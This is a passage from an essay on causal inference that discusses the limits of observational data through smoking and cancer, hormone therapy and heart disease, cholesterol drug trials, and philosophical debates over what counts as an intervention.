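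If nothing in the original model affects anything else, the proof adds an effect that does not show up in the observations. Suppose a doctor tosses two coins for each patient and gives a treatment when they match, and that patients recover when the first coin lands heads. Half of the treated patients recover, and so do half of the untreated ones. The treatment would look useless even if it cured every patient whose coins land tails and then heads, because those coins do not match and so those patients never receive it. If it did cure them, three-quarters of patients would recover if the doctor treated everyone.

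Bareinboim and colleagues see this theorem as a precise version of "no causes in, no causes out". They also warn that it does not prove causal inference impossible, since much of their field studies which assumptions make it possible.

Experiments, in turn, usually leave counterfactual questions open. Suppose that a perfect randomised experiment showed that 9% of people get lung cancer if they smoke and 1% if they do not. Both of these populations would produce that result:

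| What would happen to a person | Population 1 | Population 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer whether or not they smoke | 1% | 0% |
| Cancer only if they smoke | 8% | 9% |
| Cancer only if they do not smoke | 0% | 1% |
| No cancer either way | 91% | 90% |

If everyone smoked, 9% of each population would get cancer. Not smoking would have prevented the cancer in eight out of nine of those patients in population 1 and in all of them in population 2. No experiment can distinguish the two populations, because nobody can observe the same person both as a smoker and as a non-smoker. The proof shows how to shift almost every model slightly in this way, so that a counterfactual answer changes but no experimental result does. "Almost every" means that a model drawn at random from any smooth distribution would allow such a shift with probability 1.

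In *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference*, Ibeling and Icard (2021) ask whether data could confirm the assumptions that would fill these gaps. They call a hypothesis statistically verifiable if some series of tests almost certainly accepts it in the long run when it is true, and the chance of accepting it when it is false never exceeds a fixed limit. Such a hypothesis, when true, must remain true after any sufficiently small change in the probabilities. Otherwise, no finite sample could distinguish the true case from nearly identical false ones.

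Ibeling and Icard's main theorem is about the step from experiment to counterfactual. Experiments determine every counterfactual answer only in special cases that some tiny change would destroy. Suppose nobody ever got lung cancer without smoking. We would then know that smoking caused the cancer of every smoker who had it. But no experiment could verify that the rate among non-smokers was exactly zero, because a rate of one in a trillion would look the same. They conclude that any assumption strong enough to justify all counterfactual inferences is statistically unverifiable, even with every possible experiment.

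This result can be easy to confuse with a simpler one in the same article, about the step from observation to experiment. The simpler result is that observations never determine the results of all experiments. An assumption that fills this gap must therefore exclude some model that fits the observations perfectly, so observations alone cannot show that the assumption is true. Experiments can still provide evidence about it. For example, anyone able to assign smoking at random could distinguish a risk of 9% from a risk of 5%.

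In the smoking example, the two models predict risks of 9% and 5% if everyone smokes, so any single prediction must be wrong by at least two percentage points under one of them. Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026) prove more generally, in *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*, that the worst-case error is at least half of the largest disagreement between the models that fit the data, and that more data of the same kind cannot reduce it below that. They also trained image-recognition networks on 60,000 pictures in which the colour of the ink tracked the size of the digits. The networks made no mistakes on new pictures of the same kind. But when the researchers edited a single digit, the networks' answers differed from those based on the digits' shapes 26% of the time.

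In *The Causal Description Gap*, Emadi (2026) constructs systems in which the information missing from observations grows quickly. For example, a system might have a main switch, ten relays and ten lamps. The relays copy the main switch, and each lamp is on when the main switch and all the relays wired to it are on. Without intervention, everything is on or everything is off, whatever the wiring. There are 100 possible connections between relays and lamps, so 2¹⁰⁰ wiring diagrams produce the same observations. Describing the correct one takes about 100 bits, because there are too few shorter descriptions to give each diagram its own.

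Suppose someone forces one relay off and asks how likely a particular lamp is to be off. The probability is 1 if the relay and lamp are connected and 1/2 if they are not. Observation gives no clue which is true, so the best anyone can do is guess a number between the two, such as 3/4, and be wrong by 1/4 on average. Even ten billion observations would not reduce this error. But forcing each relay off in turn reveals all 100 connections in ten experiments.

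The figure of 1/4 applies to systems that Emadi designed to be hard, not to causal inference in general. The variables in these systems are perfectly correlated, so nobody sees a relay off while the main switch is on. He also proves that observations determine the result of every intervention if every combination of values sometimes occurs, the wiring is known, and there are no hidden common causes.

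### Whether "unverifiable from these data" means "held on faith"

A sceptic could use these theorems to revive Fisher's complaint. The surveys fit both models, the sceptic would argue, so the conclusion that smoking causes cancer came from an assumption that the surveys could not support. Cornfield and colleagues assumed that no hidden factor was common enough and dangerous enough to explain the difference. Their main reason was that nobody had thought of one, but people have often overlooked things that turned out to exist.

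The theorems, however, limit only what a particular set of variables can establish, and researchers can measure other variables. Cornfield's premise is a claim about how common a trait is among smokers and non-smokers and how much it raises the risk of cancer. Researchers can measure these quantities for any trait that someone names. Fisher named genes, and later studies of genes and twins provided the evidence he had asked for. The premise is a substantive assumption rather than an article of faith, because Fisher could propose a test of it in 1958 and others did test it.

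The sceptic can answer that the causal hierarchy theorem still applies once genes are among the observed variables, and that some other hidden factor could explain all the evidence. This is correct, and no further survey will change it. Reiss (2015), in *A Pragmatist Theory of Evidence*, compares the situation to a murder inquiry. A suspect's fingerprints on the weapon support the theory that he did it, and another suspect's alibi supports it indirectly by eliminating a rival theory. But the friend who confirms the alibi may be lying, so the detective must check that too, and in principle the checking could go on forever. Reiss argues that background knowledge and the purpose of the inquiry determine which alternatives deserve investigation and when to stop.

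That leaves room for judgement, and people with a reason to delay can always ask for one more check. But the alternative explanations become less plausible as the checks accumulate. A factor that explained the link between smoking and lung cancer today would have to be at least nine times as common among smokers as among non-smokers and differ between identical twins. It would also have to become more common in men several decades before it did in women, and have less effect on people after they stopped smoking. The theorems guarantee that someone can write down a model containing such a factor, but they give no reason to believe that the factor exists. Someone who rejects the causal conclusion because such a factor is possible is closer to relying on faith than someone who accepts the conclusion.

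Experiments also depend on this kind of judgement. Khanzadeh and colleagues describe a procedure that intervenes on a system until all remaining candidate models make the same predictions for every permitted intervention up to a certain cost. The guarantee holds only if the true model was among the candidates at the start. When it was not, the procedure could finish with no sign of a problem, although twenty further random interventions exposed 69% of these failures.

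Fisher's demand for more research was reasonable in 1958, when few people had looked for the gene. It was less reasonable to treat all the explanations as equally plausible because there had been no randomisation, when the size of the difference was already strong evidence against most of them. But Cornfield's argument depends on the difference being large. If a treatment appears to halve the risk of a disease, a hidden factor that is twice as common in one group may explain it, and twofold differences in income, education or general health are easy to find.

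## Hormone therapy and heart disease: when observation and experiment disagree

In the 1990s, many doctors thought hormone therapy protected women from heart disease after menopause. The therapy replaces oestrogen, which the ovaries largely stop producing, and women who still have a womb usually also take a second hormone, progestin. Women on the therapy had about a third less heart disease than other women, a difference small enough that a hidden common cause could explain it. When researchers assigned the therapy at random, the women who received it had slightly more heart disease than those who didn't.

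### The nurses and the trial

Much of the favourable evidence came from the Nurses' Health Study, which has sent questionnaires to 121,700 American nurses every two years since 1976. In *A Prospective, Observational Study of Postmenopausal Hormone Therapy and Primary Prevention*, Grodstein, Manson and colleagues followed 70,533 of them after menopause, for up to twenty years. Adjusted only for age, the risk of a heart attack or coronary death among women on hormones was 0.54 times the risk among women who had never taken them. The users were leaner and smoked less, and adjusting for such differences raised the figure to 0.61. Adjusting for diet, vitamins, aspirin and exercise as well raised it only to 0.64.

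Other studies had similar results. *Randomized Trials Built on Sand* cites a 1998 analysis that combined the observational studies and found a relative risk of 0.66 for oestrogen with progestin. But if healthier women chose the therapy in all of these studies, the results would all be wrong in the same direction.

The Women's Health Initiative, an American research programme, tested the combined therapy on 16,608 women aged 50 to 79. Of these, 8,506 received a daily tablet of both hormones and 8,102 a matching placebo (*Risks and benefits of estrogen plus progestin in healthy postmenopausal women*, 2002). The trial's monitoring board recommended stopping it after about five years instead of the planned eight and a half, because of breast cancer and because the overall harms outweighed the benefits. *Estrogen plus Progestin and the Risk of Coronary Heart Disease* (Manson, Hsia and colleagues,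 2003) reports the final heart disease rates, which were 39 cases a year per 10,000 women on hormones and 33 per 10,000 on placebo.

| Women taking oestrogen with progestin | Heart disease | Stroke |
|---|---|---|
| Nurses' Health Study, compared with women who never took hormones | 0.64 (0.49–0.85) | 1.45 (1.10–1.92) |
| Randomised trial, compared with placebo | 1.24 (1.00–1.54) | 1.41 (1.07–1.85) |

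The trial's figures are hazard ratios, which compare the rates of new cases in the two groups, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. The interval for heart disease widens to 0.97–1.60 when corrected for the board's repeated looks at the data. So the trial is stronger evidence that the therapy does not reduce heart disease by a third than that it harms the heart.

A hidden difference between users and non-users could explain the conflict. If the therapy multiplies the risk by 1.24, the non-users must have had about 1.24 / 0.64 = 1.9 times the users' risk for other reasons. By Cornfield's argument, a single hidden factor that explained this difference would have to be at least 1.9 times as common among non-users as among users. To explain the link between smoking and lung cancer, such a factor would have to be at least nine times as common among smokers as among non-smokers.

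This explanation is less convincing for stroke, where the results from the nurses and the trial are almost identical. Smoking, high blood pressure and poor general health also cause strokes, so if the nurses who took hormones were so much healthier, hormones should have looked safer for stroke among the nurses than in the trial. Some hidden factor might affect the heart much more than the brain, but it would have to be more specific than "healthy women take hormones".

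### Women who start and women who have already started

The two studies also compared different groups of women. The trial compared women who started the therapy with women who did not, and counted every heart attack from the first day, whereas the nurses' study compared women already taking it with women who had never taken it. Manson and colleagues found the greatest harm in the first year, when the hazard ratio was 1.81. *Point*, a commentary on how to study people who already take a drug, notes that most current users in the observational studies had already passed through this period.

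An invented example shows how badly this can mislead. Suppose that 10,000 women start a therapy and 10,000 similar women do not. In each group, only 1,000 women are vulnerable to heart attacks. For the first two years, the therapy raises their risk from 10% to 50%. For the next two years it has no effect, and vulnerable women in both groups who have not yet had a heart attack have a 10% risk.

| | On therapy | Not on therapy |
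|---|---|---|
| Heart attacks in years 1 and 2 | 500 | 100 |
| Women still free of heart attacks | 9,500 | 9,900 |
| Vulnerable women among them | 500 | 900 |
| Heart attacks in years 3 and 4 | 50 | 90 |

Researchers who recruited healthy women at the start of year 3 would find a risk of 0.53% on the therapy and 0.91% without it, a ratio of 0.58. Yet the therapy caused 360 heart attacks and prevented none in women who would otherwise have had one in the same period. The two groups were alike until the therapy changed which women remained healthy, so confounding at the start does not explain the ratio.

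The timing of the questionnaires could add to the error. Grodstein and colleagues classified each nurse's hormone use for two years by what she reported at the beginning of that period. A nurse who began taking hormones in March and had a heart attack in June would count as a non-user if her last questionnaire was in January.

Hernán, Alonso and colleagues (2008), in *Observational studies analyzed like randomized experiments*, rearranged the nurses' records to resemble the trial, treating the cohort as a sequence of small trials. In each one, they compared heart disease between eligible women who had just started the combined therapy and eligible women who had not. They kept each woman in her original group even if she later started or stopped the therapy. Epidemiologists call this method trial emulation, and they call the experiment they would have liked to run the target trial.

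The hazard ratio was now 1.42 (0.92–2.20) for the first two years and 0.96 (0.78–1.18) for the whole follow-up. On a logarithmic scale, where doubling and halving are equal steps, the change from 0.64 to 0.96 closes about three-fifths of the gap to 1.24. Hernán and colleagues attributed much of the remaining discrepancy to length of follow-up and time since menopause. The women in the trial were 63 on average, so many were long past menopause. Among the nurses, the ratio was 0.84 for those within ten years of menopause and 1.12 for the others, though both confidence intervals included 1.

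This is good evidence that hidden differences between users and non-users were not the main problem, because reanalyzing the same records would not have removed those differences. But the researchers already knew the trial's result. An emulation involves many choices, such as who is eligible and when follow-up starts, and people may look harder for mistakes when the answer seems wrong.

A second comparison gives some independent support. *Combined postmenopausal hormone therapy and cardiovascular disease*, by Prentice, Langer and colleagues, compared the women in the trial with 53,054 others in the Women's Health Initiative who made their own decisions about hormones. According to *Point*, the two groups' heart disease results were consistent once the analysis accounted for how long each woman had been on hormones when she enrolled, though this analysis was also done after the trial.

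### The assumption written as a formula

Dawid's account of causal inference lets us write down what the doctors of the 1990s assumed. Let T be 1 if a woman takes the therapy and 0 if she does not, and let Y record whether she gets heart disease. Dawid adds an indicator F for the regime. F is 1 when someone assigns her the therapy, 0 when someone assigns her no therapy, and ∅ when nobody interferes. The nurses' data come from F = ∅, and the trial was meant to produce data from F = 1 and F = 0.

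The assumption that connects them is

Y ⊥⊥ F | T,

which reads "Y is independent of F given T". In terms of probabilities, this means that for each treatment t,

P(Y | T = t, F = ∅) = P(Y | T = t, F = t).

F has no probability distribution because it labels the circumstances in which the data arise and is not an event that happens with some frequency within them. Dawid therefore extends the usual definition of independence to cover such labels.

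Grodstein and colleagues did not need anything so strong, since they allowed for smoking, weight and other traits. If U stands for all of those traits, it is enough that

Y ⊥⊥ F | (T, U) and U ⊥⊥ F.

The first condition is that, among women with the same traits, it makes no difference how a woman came to take the therapy. The second is that intervening on the therapy does not change the traits she already had. If women of every type sometimes take the therapy and sometimes do not, it follows that

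P(Y | F = t) = Σ P(Y | T = t, U = u, F = ∅) × P(U = u | F = ∅),

where the sum is over all the types u. Everything on the right can come from a cohort study.

For example, suppose the therapy does nothing, and that 3% of smokers and 1% of non-smokers get heart disease. If 20% of users smoke and 60% of non-users do, the risk is 1.4% for users and 2.2% for non-users, a ratio of 0.64. With equally many users and non-users, 40% of all the women smoke. The formula gives a risk of 0.4 × 3% + 0.6 × 1% = 1.8% with or without the therapy, which is correct. If nobody had asked about smoking, researchers would have only the ratio of 0.64, and they could not tell from the arithmetic that it misstates the therapy's effect.

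The hormone studies also show a problem that can be easy to miss in the notation. T must mean the same thing in every regime, but it meant "is taking hormones" in the nurses' study and "starts taking hormones" in the trial. Hernán and colleagues brought the results closer together largely by changing the definition of T. The population must also be the same, or the two sides of the equation may differ just because one group is older.

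Even the trial only approximated F = 1 and F = 0, because 42% of the women assigned to hormones and 38% of those assigned to placebo stopped taking their tablets during the study. Manson and colleagues also calculated a hazard ratio from the periods when women kept to their assigned treatment, and it was higher, at 1.50. They advised caution about this figure because the women decided for themselves when to stop. An analysis based on the tablets women actually took therefore needs assumptions like those of the nurses' study, even though the data come from an experiment.

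### Whether causal assumptions need causal language

Dawid (2010) warns in *Beware of the DAG!* that causal graphs seem to offer a way to draw causal conclusions from purely observational data, and that this practice needs a more explicit justification than it usually gets. The graphs T → Y and T ← Y fit the same observations, as they did for the lawn. One remedy is to add the regime as its own node, F. Then F → T → Y represents Y ⊥⊥ F | T, while F → T ← Y represents Y ⊥⊥ F, which means that treating people has no effect on Y. The two graphs now represent different statements about regimes, which people can dispute.

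Pearl (2022), in *Causation and decision*, objects that nobody could write down the right independence statements without already knowing what causes what. Doctors know that smoking damages the heart, but they do not store this knowledge as a list of independences. Pearl has worked with Dawid's notation for decades, and he says that when he looks at such a list, "I remain unsure whether I have not left out a symbol or two". He also complains that the approach excludes counterfactual questions about individual patients.

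In a reply, Dawid says he starts from a graph that already includes the regimes, and denies ever adding F to a purely observational one. He says Pearl's own graphs contain the same assumptions but leave them hidden, "and so in danger of staying unexamined". Pearl had pointed out that users of Dawid's method must judge these assumptions for every variable that someone might set, and Dawid agrees: "But of course they must!"

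They disagree more about how to record causal knowledge than about where it comes from. Both accept that someone has to supply it and that data from one regime cannot. Pearl seems right that a doctor can criticise a graph more easily than a list of independences. But saying what F = 1 would mean for hormone therapy requires deciding whether the intervention is to start the tablets or to keep taking them, while an arrow from "hormones" to "heart disease" can be drawn without deciding this.

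Pearl also describes Dawid's method as treating causal inference like prediction rather than intervention. Dawid partly accepts this, since the aim is to predict what would happen under a future intervention. If that is the aim, people can judge a way of using observational data the way they judge a weather forecaster, by comparing its predictions with what happened.

### How often the two have agreed

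Hormone therapy is a poor guide to how far observational studies usually err, because it became famous for the disagreement between those studies and trials. *Results of Observational Studies* lists other well-known disappointments, including antioxidants to prevent cancer and B vitamins to prevent heart disease, but also notes that systematic reviews have generally found no marked difference between observational studies and trials. Deliberate comparisons of the two methods are more informative than famous failures, but their results also depend on which cases the researchers chose.

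In an influential 1986 study, the economist Robert LaLonde compared experimental and non-experimental estimates of a job programme's effect on earnings. The American programme had given temporary jobs to disadvantaged workers chosen at random from applicants, and the men in it later earned almost $900 a year more than the men left out. LaLonde replaced the randomised control group with men from national surveys, as an economist without an experiment might have done. The men in the programme then appeared to earn over $15,000 less, because most men in the surveys had never been in comparable difficulty. Standard adjustments reduced the error but gave different answers, many of them far from the experimental result.

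Thomas Fraker and Rebecca Maynard made a similar comparison the following year, and the results were little better. According to *Why Correlation Usually ≠ Causation*, an essay by the independent writer Gwern Branwen, none of their twelve estimates for one group in a jobs programme was reasonably close to the experimental effect. For another group, only four of the twelve estimates were reasonably close.

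Medical comparisons have been more favourable to observational studies, though not uniformly. *Virtual controls as an alternative to randomized controlled trials* describes a 1982 study by Sacks, which found that patients from earlier years made a misleading control group because they did worse than the controls in randomised trials. It also describes a review by Concato and colleagues of 99 studies on five clinical topics, where the average results of observational studies and trials were "remarkably similar". However, five topics is a small sample, and averages can agree even when individual studies err in opposite directions.

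The RCT-DUPLICATE project, which Shirley Wang, Sebastian Schneeweiss and colleagues reported in 2023, was more systematic. They used American insurance records to emulate 32 drug trials and registered the plan for each emulation before running it. They measured agreement in several ways, including the correlation between the trial and emulation results and how often the emulation's estimate fell inside the trial's 95% confidence interval.

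| | All 32 trials | 16 that the records could imitate closely | The other 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 0.82 | 0.93 | 0.53 |
| Estimate inside the trial's interval | 66% | 88% | 50% |

Perfect agreement is too high a standard, because if two identical trials of the same size differ only by chance, the second estimate falls inside the first one's 95% interval about 83% of the time. Agreement for the closely imitated trials was therefore about as good as repeating the trials might produce. But the researchers divided the trials into these two groups after seeing the results. They had also chosen all 32 trials because insurance records seemed likely to contain the important confounders and outcomes, so the figures do not describe observational research in general.

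Observational estimates have a much worse record in advertising. In *Close Enough?* (2023), Brett Gordon, Robert Moakler and Florian Zettelmeyer compared 663 randomised experiments on Facebook with estimates that ignored the randomisation. They used modern machine learning to adjust for more than 5,000 facts about each user. For outcomes such as purchases, the typical advertisement produced a 5% increase in the experiments, but the better of their two methods put it at 24%. The platform shows advertisements to people it predicts will respond, so the people who see them tend to be those who would have bought more anyway.

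Later methods have not entirely removed LaLonde's problem either. Guido Imbens and Yiqing Xu reanalysed his data in a 2025 article and found that modern methods give stable estimates when the trainees and the comparison group contain similar people, but that these estimates may still not be causal. They recommend placebo tests, such as estimating the programme's "effect" on earnings from before it began. Since the programme could not have changed those earnings, any apparent effect must come from differences between the groups.

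### Two readings of the record

Branwen is pessimistic about the record, writing that even the best correlational research "struggles to outperform a coin flip" in predicting the results of randomised experiments. Branwen suggests an explanation: as a system grows, the number of correlated pairs of variables may grow much faster than the number of pairs in which one variable affects the other.

Suppose one variable affects ten others, which do not affect one another. There are ten causal pairs, but the ten effects also form 45 pairs that correlate only because of their common cause, so 18% of the correlations are causal. With forty effects, there are 40 causal pairs and 780 others, and the share falls to 5%. Branwen admits to having no general proof that real systems behave this way. In a comment included in the essay, the statistician Ilya Shpitser agrees that two variables can be dependent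 in many more ways than one can affect the other, but knows of no exact count.

The argument is a good reason to distrust a correlation found by searching a large dataset. It applies less well to the RCT-DUPLICATE emulations, which began with drugs that researchers already had reasons to test, compared people starting different treatments, and adjusted for known confounders. Comparing those results to a coin flip understates their accuracy. The comparison fits the early job-training studies better, and calling the advertising estimates even "roughly right" would overstate their accuracy.

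How often observational studies succeed therefore depends on the method and on how people come to receive the treatment. Doctors choosing between two similar drugs may have little reason to give one of them to healthier patients, whereas an advertising system selects people for reasons closely tied to the outcome.

### What a good record would justify

A good record could justify a margin of error for the step from one regime to another. Suppose that an emulation gives a hazard ratio of 0.80, with a confidence interval of 0.72–0.89. That interval allows only for chance. Suppose also that in many similar comparisons, emulations had missed the truth in either direction, with a standard deviation of 0.15 on the logarithmic scale beyond what chance explained. The standard error from chance alone is about 0.054, so the combined error is

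√(0.054² + 0.15²) = 0.16,

and the interval becomes 0.59–1.09. The drug may still help, but the study no longer excludes the possibility that it does nothing. A larger cohort would reduce the 0.054 and leave the 0.15 as it was.

Using the record in this way replaces the assumption that Y ⊥⊥ F | (T, U) holds exactly with the weaker assumption that it fails by about as much as it usually has. This is an induction from past comparisons to a new one, so it still faces Hume's problem of why the past should guide the future. It also requires judging that the new question resembles the old ones. Researchers can compare the two regimes only where someone has run an experiment, but they most want observational answers where nobody has, perhaps because an experiment would be unethical or take forty years. Those questions may differ from the others in ways that affect the error.

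That judgement is a substantive assumption, and researchers can test some of it. They can check whether the errors for one group of drugs predict the errors for another. They can also publish emulations of trials that are still running, as predictions that the trials can prove wrong. Hernán and colleagues were instead explaining a disagreement that was already known.

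## Cholesterol and heart disease: which actions count as interventions

In the hormone studies, "taking hormones" meant something different among the nurses than in the trial, and researchers could see the difference once they looked for it. Cholesterol is a harder case because someone may change it without realising that there is more than one way to do so. Blood carries cholesterol in several kinds of particle, including low-density lipoprotein (LDL) and high-density lipoprotein (HDL), and a rise in either can raise a person's total cholesterol.

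*Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations* (Spirtes and Scheines, 2004) gives an invented example in which LDL causes heart disease, HDL prevents it, and the researchers know only about total cholesterol.

| HDL | LDL | Total cholesterol | Share of people | Risk of heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | 48% | 40% |
| High | Low | Medium | 12% | 10% |
| Low | High | Medium | 32% | 80% |
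| High | High | High | 8% | 30% |

In a survey of this population, 61% of people with medium cholesterol would have heart disease, compared with 48% of people overall. But if doctors gave everyone medium cholesterol, the risk would be 10% with high HDL and low LDL, and 80% with low HDL and high LDL. Setting total cholesterol to medium can therefore mean different actions with different effects.

Random assignment does not solve this problem. A trial of a drug that produced high HDL and low LDL would find a risk of 10%, and so would every repetition with the same drug. Spirtes and Scheines point out that nothing in the trial would show how much the result depended on the method used to change total cholesterol. The result would be correct for that drug but misleading if taken as the effect of total cholesterol itself.

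Ambiguity can also mislead people who infer causal graphs from data. Suppose that high HDL raises the risk of a second disease from 20% to 90%, and that high LDL causes a third disease. Both diseases correlate with total cholesterol but not with each other. Someone using a standard method would conclude that total cholesterol causes neither disease, because a common cause would normally make the two correlate. But raising total cholesterol by raising HDL would cause many cases of the second disease. When Spirtes and Scheines allow for ambiguous actions, the method's output changes from "no effect" to "can't tell".

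The ambiguity is sometimes harmless. If the risk of heart disease depended only on total cholesterol, both ways of reaching medium cholesterol would have the same effect on that risk. They would still have different effects on the second disease, so an action can be clear enough for one question and too vague for another.

### What happened when drugs raised HDL

Real researchers separated LDL from HDL long ago, but HDL turned out to have similar problems. *High-Density Lipoprotein Function and Dysfunction in Health and Disease* traces HDL's reputation as "good cholesterol" to the Framingham Heart Study, which followed 2,815 Americans for twelve years and found more heart disease among those with low HDL. Larger studies found the same association, and companies developed drugs to raise HDL.

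Several of these drugs block CETP, a protein that moves cholesterol out of HDL and into other particles. *Atherosclerosis Residual Lipid Risk* reports that the first of them, torcetrapib, raised HDL and lowered LDL but increased cardiovascular events by 25%. It also raised blood pressure. Dalcetrapib had no effect on cardiovascular events among 15,871 patients over 2.6 years, according to *The Role of Emerging Risk Factors in Cardiovascular Outcomes*. Anacetrapib reduced coronary events, but *Cholesteryl ester transfer protein (CETP) as a drug target for cardiovascular disease* notes that researchers attributed this to lower LDL. The vitamin niacin also raises HDL. *Inflammatory therapeutic targets in coronary atherosclerosis* describes a trial in which 25,673 patients took either niacin or a placebo on top of standard treatment for 3.9 years. The two groups did not differ in major cardiovascular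 events, but the niacin group had more diabetes.

| Drug | HDL | Other changes | Effect on cardiovascular events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Torcetrapib | Higher | Lower LDL, higher blood pressure | 25% increase |
| Dalcetrapib | 30% higher | No change in LDL | None found |
| Anacetrapib | Higher | Lower LDL | 9% lower odds of coronary events |
| Niacin | Higher | Lower LDL and triglycerides (another blood fat) | None found |

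Dalcetrapib provides the best test of HDL because it did not change LDL. The torcetrapib result is poor evidence that HDL is harmful, since higher blood pressure could explain it. Anacetrapib also lowered LDL, so its result is poor evidence that HDL is beneficial. The niacin trial tested a combination, because patients also took a second drug to reduce flushing.

The dalcetrapib patients had recently had a heart attack or a similar emergency, so a lifetime of high HDL might still protect people. Researchers can help to answer this with Mendelian randomisation, which compares people who inherited different variants of a gene, since chance largely determines which of a parent's two copies a child receives. Armitage, Holmes and Preiss (2019), in *Cholesteryl Ester Transfer Protein Inhibition for Preventing Cardiovascular Events*, note that some variants of the CETP gene are associated with higher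 HDL and less heart disease. But these variants are also associated with lower LDL, so, as with anacetrapib, the benefit could come from either change. Other researchers have used HDL-raising variants from elsewhere in the genome. Two such studies, with over 165,000 participants, suggested that low HDL is a sign of other problems and that HDL does not itself protect the heart, although the review of CETP as a drug target calls the genetic evidence on HDL inconclusive.

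The evidence on LDL is much stronger. Genetic studies and trials of several classes of LDL-lowering drugs support a causal role for LDL in heart disease. If different ways of lowering LDL all reduce heart disease, it matters less that "lower LDL" does not name a single action.

Defenders of HDL have another explanation for the failed trials. *Quo Vadis after AEGIS* points out that niacin and CETP inhibitors increase the number of large HDL particles and may enrich HDL with harmful proteins, so the drugs may not have raised the sort of HDL that protects the heart. That could be true, but if researchers decided after every failure that the drug had raised the wrong HDL, no trial could count against the claim that HDL protects people. The explanation for torcetrapib's failure is better, because researchers can measure a patient's blood pressure without knowing whether the patient later had a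 heart attack.

### Woodward's definition of an intervention

James Woodward explains causation in terms of interventions, but doesn't require an agent to carry them out. His definition of an intervention, in *Making Things Happen* (2003), helps to separate good excuses from bad ones. It sets four conditions for I to be an intervention on X with respect to Y. Here I can be the assignment of a drug, X the patient's HDL level and Y heart disease.

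1. *I causes X.* The drug has to change HDL.
2. *I takes control of X.* For some values of I, X depends only on I and no longer on its other causes. A drug that adds 30% to whatever HDL a patient already had does not strictly meet this condition, because diet and genes still matter. Many writers also accept this weaker sort of control.
3. *I affects Y only through X.* Torcetrapib fails this condition if its effect on blood pressure also damages the heart.
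4. *I is statistically independent of any other cause of Y that acts by a route avoiding X.* Doctors who gave the drug to their healthiest patients would violate this condition, and random assignment prevents them from doing so.

Roughly, X causes Y if some possible intervention on X would change Y or its probability.

Critics object that this account is circular because it explains causation in terms of interventions and interventions in terms of causes. Woodward replies that he never meant to define causation in non-causal terms. He adds that none of the conditions requires knowing whether X causes Y. Researchers need to know that the drug raises HDL and does not affect the heart except through HDL, but they can know both without knowing whether HDL protects the heart.

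This is a good reply for any single experiment, including those with the shuffled cards and the fertiliser, but it does not explain how anyone established the first causal claim. To learn that a drug raises blood pressure, researchers need an intervention on the drug, and that intervention must also meet four conditions. Michael Baumgartner and Isabelle Drouet argued in 2013 that, for this reason, nobody can show that something is an intervention using Woodward's theory alone. In practice, researchers stop at claims they have other good reasons to believe, such as that a random number generator does not affect the heart.

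Total cholesterol causes a different problem for the definition. Any action that changes the total does so by changing LDL or HDL, which themselves affect the heart. If these effects count as routes separate from the total, no action is an intervention on total cholesterol. *Phenomenological Causality* (Janzing and Garrido Mejia, 2022) describes the same difficulty with dividing a day into work, exercise, sleep and everything else. The hours must add up to 24, so an extra hour of exercise has to replace an hour of something else. An experiment can show what happens when people exercise instead of working, but not what an extra hour of exercise does when the rest of the day stays the same.

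### An experiment that cannot fail

The charge of circularity is more serious for Pearl's definition of an intervention than for Woodward's. Pearl requires an intervention on X to leave every other mechanism intact, including any by which X affects Y. Checking this seems to require already knowing about the link that the experiment is supposed to test. Jørgensen and colleagues illustrate the problem with a dialogue in their article on causal models and representations, which criticised the unstated link between actions and interventions.

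Omar has measured two quantities, A and B, which both have an average of 0. A has a variance of 1, B has a variance of 2, and their covariance is 1. He is sure that they have no hidden common cause, but he does not know which one affects the other. Sofia is sure that A causes B. In her model, B equals A plus independent noise, so setting B to 5 should leave A's average at 0 and its variance at 1.

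After Omar's first attempt, B still varies, and Sofia says he has not set it to 5. After his second, B is always 5 but A is always 1. Sofia says he has intervened on A as well, and that he must change only B. After his third, B is always 5 and A has an average of 0 and a variance of 1. Sofia says her prediction was correct.

Someone who believed that B causes A could have done the same thing. In that model, setting B to 5 gives A an average of 2.5 and a variance of 0.5. This person would reject Omar's third attempt, saying he must have interfered with A, and would wait for an attempt that gave those values. Sofia's prediction now amounts to "If you set B to 5 without changing A, then B will be 5 and A will not have changed", which is true whether A causes B or B causes A.

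An "interpretation", as Jørgensen and colleagues use the word, specifies which actions count as which interventions. Sofia's interpretation is taken directly from the usual mathematical definition. An action counts as a given intervention if it gives the chosen variables their new rules, leaves the rules for all other variables unchanged, and creates no dependence that the graph excludes. Multiplying the rules gives the probabilities of all outcomes, so any action that meets these conditions must produce exactly the result that the model predicts. An action with a different result therefore doesn't count as that intervention, so no experiment can contradict a model that fits the observations.

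The same thing could happen on the lawn. Someone who believes that green grass turns on the sprinkler predicts that if a neighbour turns on the tap, the grass will be green 51% of the time. If it is green every time, they can say that the neighbour must have done something to the grass too.

Jørgensen and colleagues say that this result follows immediately from the definitions. It matters because people commonly assume that a randomised experiment can refute a causal model. An experiment can do so only if there is a way to decide which intervention it carried out without first checking whether the model's prediction was correct.

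### Four reasonable rules that lead back to the circle

One might hope to write down some sensible requirements for an interpretation and find one that satisfies them all. Jørgensen and colleagues consider four:

- *Matching results.* If an action produces exactly the result that the model predicts for an intervention, it counts as that intervention.
- *No double meanings.* One action cannot count as two interventions for which the model predicts different results.
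- *No dependence on the list.* Whether an action counts as an intervention does not depend on which other interventions the modeller is considering.
- *No new dependences.* If an action makes variables depend on each other in a way that the graph forbids, it does not count as any intervention.

They prove that any interpretation satisfying all four is the circular one, at least for actions that change the distribution of the variables. Suppose an action counts as some intervention, such as "set B to 5". Because the action creates no forbidden dependence, some intervention in the model predicts its result exactly, though it may have to replace the rule for every variable. We can add this second intervention to the list. By the rule about matching results, the action counts as the second intervention. It also still counts as "set B to 5", because adding to the list makes no difference. One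 action cannot have two meanings, so the model must predict the same result for both interventions. The prediction for "set B to 5" was therefore correct, and the same argument works for every other case.

Experiments can refute causal models only if we give up at least one of these rules. Giving up only the last one helps very little, because a model with an arrow between every pair of variables rules out no dependences and would still pass every test.

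### What it costs to let experiments refute a model

Jørgensen and colleagues try out the alternatives on cholesterol. In their simplified example, LDL and HDL vary independently, each with a variance of 1, and heart disease is a score:

heart disease = 2 × LDL − HDL + noise.

A modeller who sees only total cholesterol and heart disease finds that the heart disease score is, on average, 0.5 points higher for each extra unit of total cholesterol. The model "total cholesterol → heart disease" therefore predicts that raising everyone's total cholesterol by one unit will raise the average score by 0.5 points.

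| How the total rises by one unit | Predicted change in score | Actual change |
|---|---|---|
| LDL rises by 1 | +0.5 | +2 |
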